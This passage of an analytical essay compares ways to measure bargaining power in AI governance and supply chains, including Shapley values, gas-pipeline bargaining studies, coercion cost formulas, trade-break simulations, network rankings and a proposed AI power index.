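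The sociologist Max Weber, whom Singh and Reuel quote, defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. Power in this sense depends on the particular aim and on who resists it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the related argument that South Korea, Singapore and India can influence AI governance by acting as intermediaries between the United States and China, for example by delaying a commitment or by certifying systems that neither rival trusts the other to check. Their influence would depend on the rivalry, and a list of the most powerful countries would not show it.

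I think these episodes support only narrower claims, each about two actors, one decision and a date. In February 2026, the Defense Department could threaten much of Anthropic's business but could not get it to allow Claude in autonomous weapons. By September, Anthropic could no longer leave the department without a leading model by refusing to sell it one. Combining such claims into a score would require deciding how much each decision matters, and the Pentagon, Anthropic and California would each decide that differently.

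Even a claim about two actors can miss the main effect of a threat, which may be on others. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. If other AI companies have since accepted terms they would once have refused, the threat worked on companies outside the dispute.

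## What can measure leverage when there is no vote?

Nvidia and TSMC don't settle their dealings by vote, and neither did the Defense Department and Anthropic. Researchers who study bargaining, trade and networks can measure power without a voting rule. They calculate what each party adds to a joint gain, what it would lose if a partner cut it off, or its position in a network of deals. Some propose combining several of these measures into one score.

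### Sharing a joint gain

The three-supplier game gave the designer, the foundry and the toolmaker a third of the power each because it allowed only two results, a chip or no chip. The Shapley value also allows results in between. It starts from a number *v*(*S*) for every group *S*, the gain that the group could make by itself, and averages each party's added contributions with the same weights as the Shapley-Shubik index:

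$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If every group is worth either 0 or 1, the two are identical.

Suppose the three companies can gain 100 together and nothing in any smaller group. Whoever joins last adds all 100, so each company gets 33.3. Now suppose the designer and the foundry could make 40 without the toolmaker, perhaps by using another company's machines to print less advanced chips. I invented these numbers to show the effect of a partial substitute.

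| Joining order | Designer adds | Foundry adds | Toolmaker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, foundry, toolmaker | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Foundry, designer, toolmaker | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Designer, toolmaker, foundry | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Toolmaker, designer, foundry | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Foundry, toolmaker, designer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Toolmaker, foundry, designer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The toolmaker's share falls by one point for every three points the other two could make without it. A voting game would have to count the less advanced chips as either a success, making the toolmaker a dummy with no share, or a failure, leaving it with a third.

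### A test on gas pipelines

*Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) applies the Shapley value to the pipelines that carried Russian gas to western Europe. It uses pipeline costs, production costs and demand to estimate the profit that each possible group drawn from seven countries could make. With the existing pipelines, Russia and Ukraine could earn 92% of the profit that they and Belarus could earn together, while Russia and Belarus could earn 51% without Ukraine. Averaging what each country adds to the profit over the six orders in which the three could join gives Russia 57%, Ukraine 32% and Belarus 11%.

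Russia could also bypass the transit countries by building new pipelines. The most expensive option was Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany, which needed no transit country. In the model, the seven countries together would build no new pipelines, because the old ones could carry all the gas they wanted to sell. But the possibility of building them still cut Ukraine's share by two thirds. Nord Stream mattered more than all the other options together.

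New pipelines take years, so Hubert and Ikonnikova averaged the results with and without them. They gave the case with new pipelines a weight of

$$\alpha = (1+r)^{-\tau}$$

where *τ* is the delay in years and *r* is the rate at which governments discount the future. They guessed four years and 10%, which gives new pipelines a weight of 68%.

They then compared these shares with Russia's agreements with Ukraine and Belarus in 2001 and 2002. They added up the gas Russia gave Ukraine for transit, the fees it paid Belarus and the discounts both countries got on their own gas imports.

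| Country | Shapley value, existing pipelines | Shapley value, new pipelines at once | Shapley value, four-year delay | Nucleolus, four-year delay | Estimate from the real deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57.1% | 82.4% | 74.5% | 87.5% | – |
| Ukraine | 31.8% | 10.1% | 16.8% | 10% | 17.0–22.4% |
| Belarus | 11.1% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 5.7–6.5% |

The Shapley value with a four-year delay comes very close to both countries' shares as estimated from the deals. But the test compares only two shares, and a different guess about the delay could have put Ukraine's predicted share anywhere from 10% to 32%. The estimates also depend on what Ukraine and Belarus would have paid for gas without pipelines to offer. With other assumptions about prices and costs, Ukraine's estimated share ranges from 13.6% to 26.9%.

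The comparison with the nucleolus, the rival rule from the EU budget studies, is more robust. The nucleolus gives Belarus between 2% and 4% whatever the delay, and the real deals gave it more than that under every cost assumption Hubert and Ikonnikova tried. According to *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019), Hubert and Cobanli assumed in 2015 that governments judged their power by the Shapley value, and could then explain why some of three major pipeline projects succeeded and others failed. The nucleolus predicted investments that contradicted what the countries did.

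*Gas Pipelines and Power* (Hubert 2023) suggests that a pipeline may be worth its cost for the bargaining power it brings, even if nobody needs it to supply gas. A government could have a similar reason to subsidise a second source of advanced chips. Even if the new factory's chips cost more, the factory might reduce what the government has to concede to the first supplier.

The main difficulty with the Shapley value is that it requires knowing what every group could earn. Geography and construction costs gave a reasonable estimate for gas, and every group without Russia earned nothing. I know of no comparable figures for AI chips. Chinese and American supply chains also compete, so one group's profit depends on what the other achieves. Hubert and Ikonnikova warn that they couldn't apply their method directly to competing supply routes.

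Their model also counts only money. They thought this was reasonable for 2001 and 2002, when Russia took a fairly commercial attitude to its neighbours. It would be much less reasonable for the ASML talks, where the United States wanted limits on Chinese chip production rather than a share of the profits.

### The cost of being cut off

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures the power of a country that threatens to withhold its goods or services. It compares how well the target would do with access to everything and after losing the coercing country's inputs. A target gives in only if complying leaves it better off than being cut off would.

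Their measure needs to know how much each target spends on domestic and foreign inputs, and how easily it can replace one with another. The standard formula for this kind of model shows the effect on a single input. If a buyer loses the suppliers that provided a share *s* of the input, its cost rises by a factor of

$$(1-s)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is 5 and a supplier's price rises by 1% relative to its rivals' prices, the supplier's sales fall by about 5% relative to theirs. I calculated the rise in cost for three elasticities.

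| Share of the input lost | Cost rise, σ = 3 | Cost rise, σ = 5 | Cost rise, σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| 85% | 158% | 61% | 21% |
| 95% | 347% | 111% | 35% |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The cost of losing a supplier rises much faster as that supplier's share of an input approaches 100%. Clayton and colleagues therefore argue that controlling 95% of an input gives much more leverage than controlling 85%, and that a country can become much safer by finding a small second source. This matters most for chokepoints such as advanced packaging and leading-edge lithography.

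They estimate that American power relies on financial services, while almost all Chinese power comes from manufacturing. For many countries, the United States and its allies supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that come from abroad or could be cut off. The model also gives dominant countries a reason for restraint, because if they threaten others too freely, those countries build alternatives and the threats lose their power. ASML's finance chief made a similar argument about Chinese toolmakers.

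The weakness of this approach is that its results depend heavily on the elasticity. At a 95% share, the cost rise in the table varies tenfold with the value chosen. Economists usually estimate elasticities from ordinary price changes, and those estimates may be a poor guide to what happens when a chip maker loses its only source of a machine within a month.

*International Power* (2025) models a government that will threaten to cut off one kind of export but can't say in advance which. The government's expected leverage is the share of the target's imports that come from the threatening country, averaged across sectors, with more weight on sectors where buyers find it hard to switch suppliers. This average suits a study of many disputes over many years, but it is less useful if one knows that the dispute will be about lithography.

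### A complete break between two countries

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, calculated what would happen if all trade between two countries stopped, for each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. They define power as the ability to harm another country more than oneself. For each input, the share of its budget that a buyer can still spend after the break is

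$$t = \alpha - \tau(1-\delta)\,a$$

Here *α* is the share of the buyer's budget that went on the input before, and *a* is the part of that share that came from the barred country. *δ* is the fraction of that trade that gets through anyway, and *τ* is the fraction of the blocked trade that is not replaced. Suppose a company spends 20% of its budget on chips, and 15 of those points go to the barred country. If a tenth of that trade gets through and half of the rest is not replaced, the company loses 6.75 points and can still spend 13.25 on chips. The model then follows the shortage through 50 industries in every country, since a company that makes less also buys and sells less.

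In the median pair of countries, a break would cause one to lose more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other, and only one pair in seven is close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. In each of its 79 pairings, the United States would lose a smaller share than its partner, and the same is true of China in all but one of its pairings.

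Economic size explains most of the differences in power on this measure, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The trade balance explains almost none of them, and the United States is more powerful than China even though it runs large trade deficits with China.

This result fits the ASML talks, in which the United States had less to fear from a break than the Netherlands. It doesn't fit the rare-earth dispute well, because the United States gave up its 50% rule even though a complete break would have hurt China more. Neither government was considering a complete break. China threatened only the supply of a few inputs that American manufacturers couldn't quickly replace.

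Fifty industries are also too few to separate EUV machines from other machinery, so the calculation can't identify the chokepoints that matter most for AI. And it assumes fixed prices, so it describes the first shock of a break. Over several years, buyers could find or build more substitutes.

### Position in a network

The AI supply chain map by Cen and colleagues has 37,472 links, including sales, investments, partnerships and regulation. Different ways of counting put different organisations first.

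| Measure | What gives a high score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many links | Google |
| Betweenness | Lying on the shortest routes between other organisations | Google |
| PageRank | Links from organisations that are themselves well connected | OpenAI |
| Two-step reach | Many customers and partners, and many customers of those | Nvidia |
| SpringRank | Supplying others without depending on them | TSMC |

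ASML appears in none of the paper's lists of leaders, which cover the 15 organisations with the most links, the six with the highest SpringRank and the ten that connect the most separate clusters in AI hardware. Its best-documented relationship in the paper is its €1.3 billion investment in the French AI developer Mistral, which gave it about 11% of the company and an advisory seat. ASML barely appears because it sells to chip makers, while the map's coverage is best close to the AI developers from which the search started.

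A count of links also ignores how much each link matters. In AI hardware, the links are spread about as evenly as if 18 organisations shared them equally, even though EUV machines have only one supplier. Microsoft and OpenAI are linked in all 48 months that the map covers, but we can't tell from this which of them could make the other change its plans.

### Who could block a repair

Counting links between pairs can also miss problems that appear only in groups of three. Uchiyama (2026), in *Links Are Not Enough*, gives the example of three countries that accept one another's product certificates. A company may still have to pass three different tests, because nobody has made the three agreements consistent.

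He calls a procedure that compares all three agreements a *check*. The *coherence gap* is the strength of the signal that the least visible inconsistency would produce across all the checks:

$$\Gamma = \min_{\lVert z \rVert = 1} \lVert Dz \rVert^2$$

Here *z* is an inconsistency of a fixed size, and *Dz* lists the mismatches that the checks would find. If Γ is 0, at least one inconsistency escapes every check.

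Uchiyama applied this to the trade agreements of 80 economies in 2022. In total, 1,771 pairs had an agreement, and in 23,891 groups of three every pair had one. He counted a group as checked if all three belonged to a common treaty, as 17,651 did. The gap was 0. Adding 76 well-chosen checks raised it only to 0.0035, and adding all the missing ones raised it to 0.97. He then recalculated the highest gap that some of the countries could reach without the others.

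| Who takes part | Highest coherence gap |
|---|---|
| All 80 economies | 0.97 |
| All except Germany | 0.97 |
| All except the United States | 0.22 |
| All except Costa Rica | 0.079 |
| All except Ukraine | 0.071 |
| 27 economies chosen for their effect, mostly outside the EU | 0.33 |
| Only the EU's members and the United Kingdom | 0.0035 |

Ukraine has 36 trade partners and Germany has 56. But Ukraine's partners belong to separate blocs, and few treaties include both Ukraine and partners from different blocs. Only checks that involve Ukraine can close those gaps. The EU can't repair the network alone because the weakest spots are outside the EU.

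This becomes a voting game without a vote if we set a target for the gap and call a coalition winning if it can reach the target. No economy has a veto if the target is 0.071 or lower. At 0.29, ten economies have one, including Ukraine, Costa Rica, Japan and the United States. If they bargain patiently, the ten split the whole gain equally, so Costa Rica gets as much as the United States, and the other 70 get nothing.

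I doubt that Costa Rica could get anything like that in practice. Uchiyama has no data on real checks and uses membership of a common treaty as a proxy. The repair is also hypothetical, and a government that doesn't care about it would concede nothing to Ukraine. The method could still be useful if governments start to accept one another's safety tests for AI models. It could find countries that matter because they connect rival blocs, which is the role Tran sees for South Korea, Singapore and India.

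### Combining several dimensions

A group of researchers has proposed an *AI Power Disparity Index*, which would track how AI shifts power between groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B otherwise wouldn't. The proposal breaks this relationship into several dimensions:

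- *bases*, the resources that A has;
- *means*, the ways in which A uses them to influence B;
- *scope*, the actions of B that A can affect;
- *degree*, how likely B is to take those actions.

It also considers what it costs A to try, what it costs B to refuse, and how many Bs there are.

The dispute over Claude shows why the dimensions need to be separate. The Defense Department's bases, its budget and legal powers, were large. Its means were a deadline and two threats, and the scope was Anthropic's two restrictions. The degree was zero because Anthropic refused. A score based on resources alone would have put the department far ahead of Anthropic.

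The index has no scores yet. Its designers recommend using the *Delphi method* to choose the indicators and the way to combine them. Experts would answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, which makes it harder for one forceful person to sway the rest.

The designers list common mistakes in measuring power, such as reducing it to resources like money or to a single dimension. But they also want an aggregate that policymakers can understand and follow over time, like the Human Development Index, and any aggregate needs weights. Suppose one group scores 9 out of 10 for bases and 3 for degree, while another scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the first group leads 6 to 5.5. If degree counts for 60%, the second leads 5.8 to 5.4. Even if a panel agreed on the weights, that wouldn't show they were right, so I would trust the separate scores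 more than the total.

The proposal also covers only power that somebody uses. The foreign direct product rule would therefore be hard to score in the ASML talks, since any effect it had on the Dutch came without the United States using it.

### Matching the question to the measure

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How would parties that need one another divide a gain? | Shapley value | Somebody must estimate what every possible group could earn |
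| Would a buyer accept a particular demand? | Cost of losing the supplier, compared with the cost of complying | Depends on how easily the buyer can switch, which is hard to know before a cut-off |
| Which of two countries would a complete trade break hurt more? | Each country's loss as a share of its economy | Broad industries hide chokepoints, and governments rarely threaten a complete break |
| Which organisations have the most connections? | Network rankings | Count reported links, whatever their importance |
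| Who could make an arrangement fail by staying out? | Remove each party in turn and recalculate | Needs a target that the parties really want to reach |
| Is one group gaining power over others as AI spreads? | Composite score, with each dimension shown separately | The total depends on the weights |
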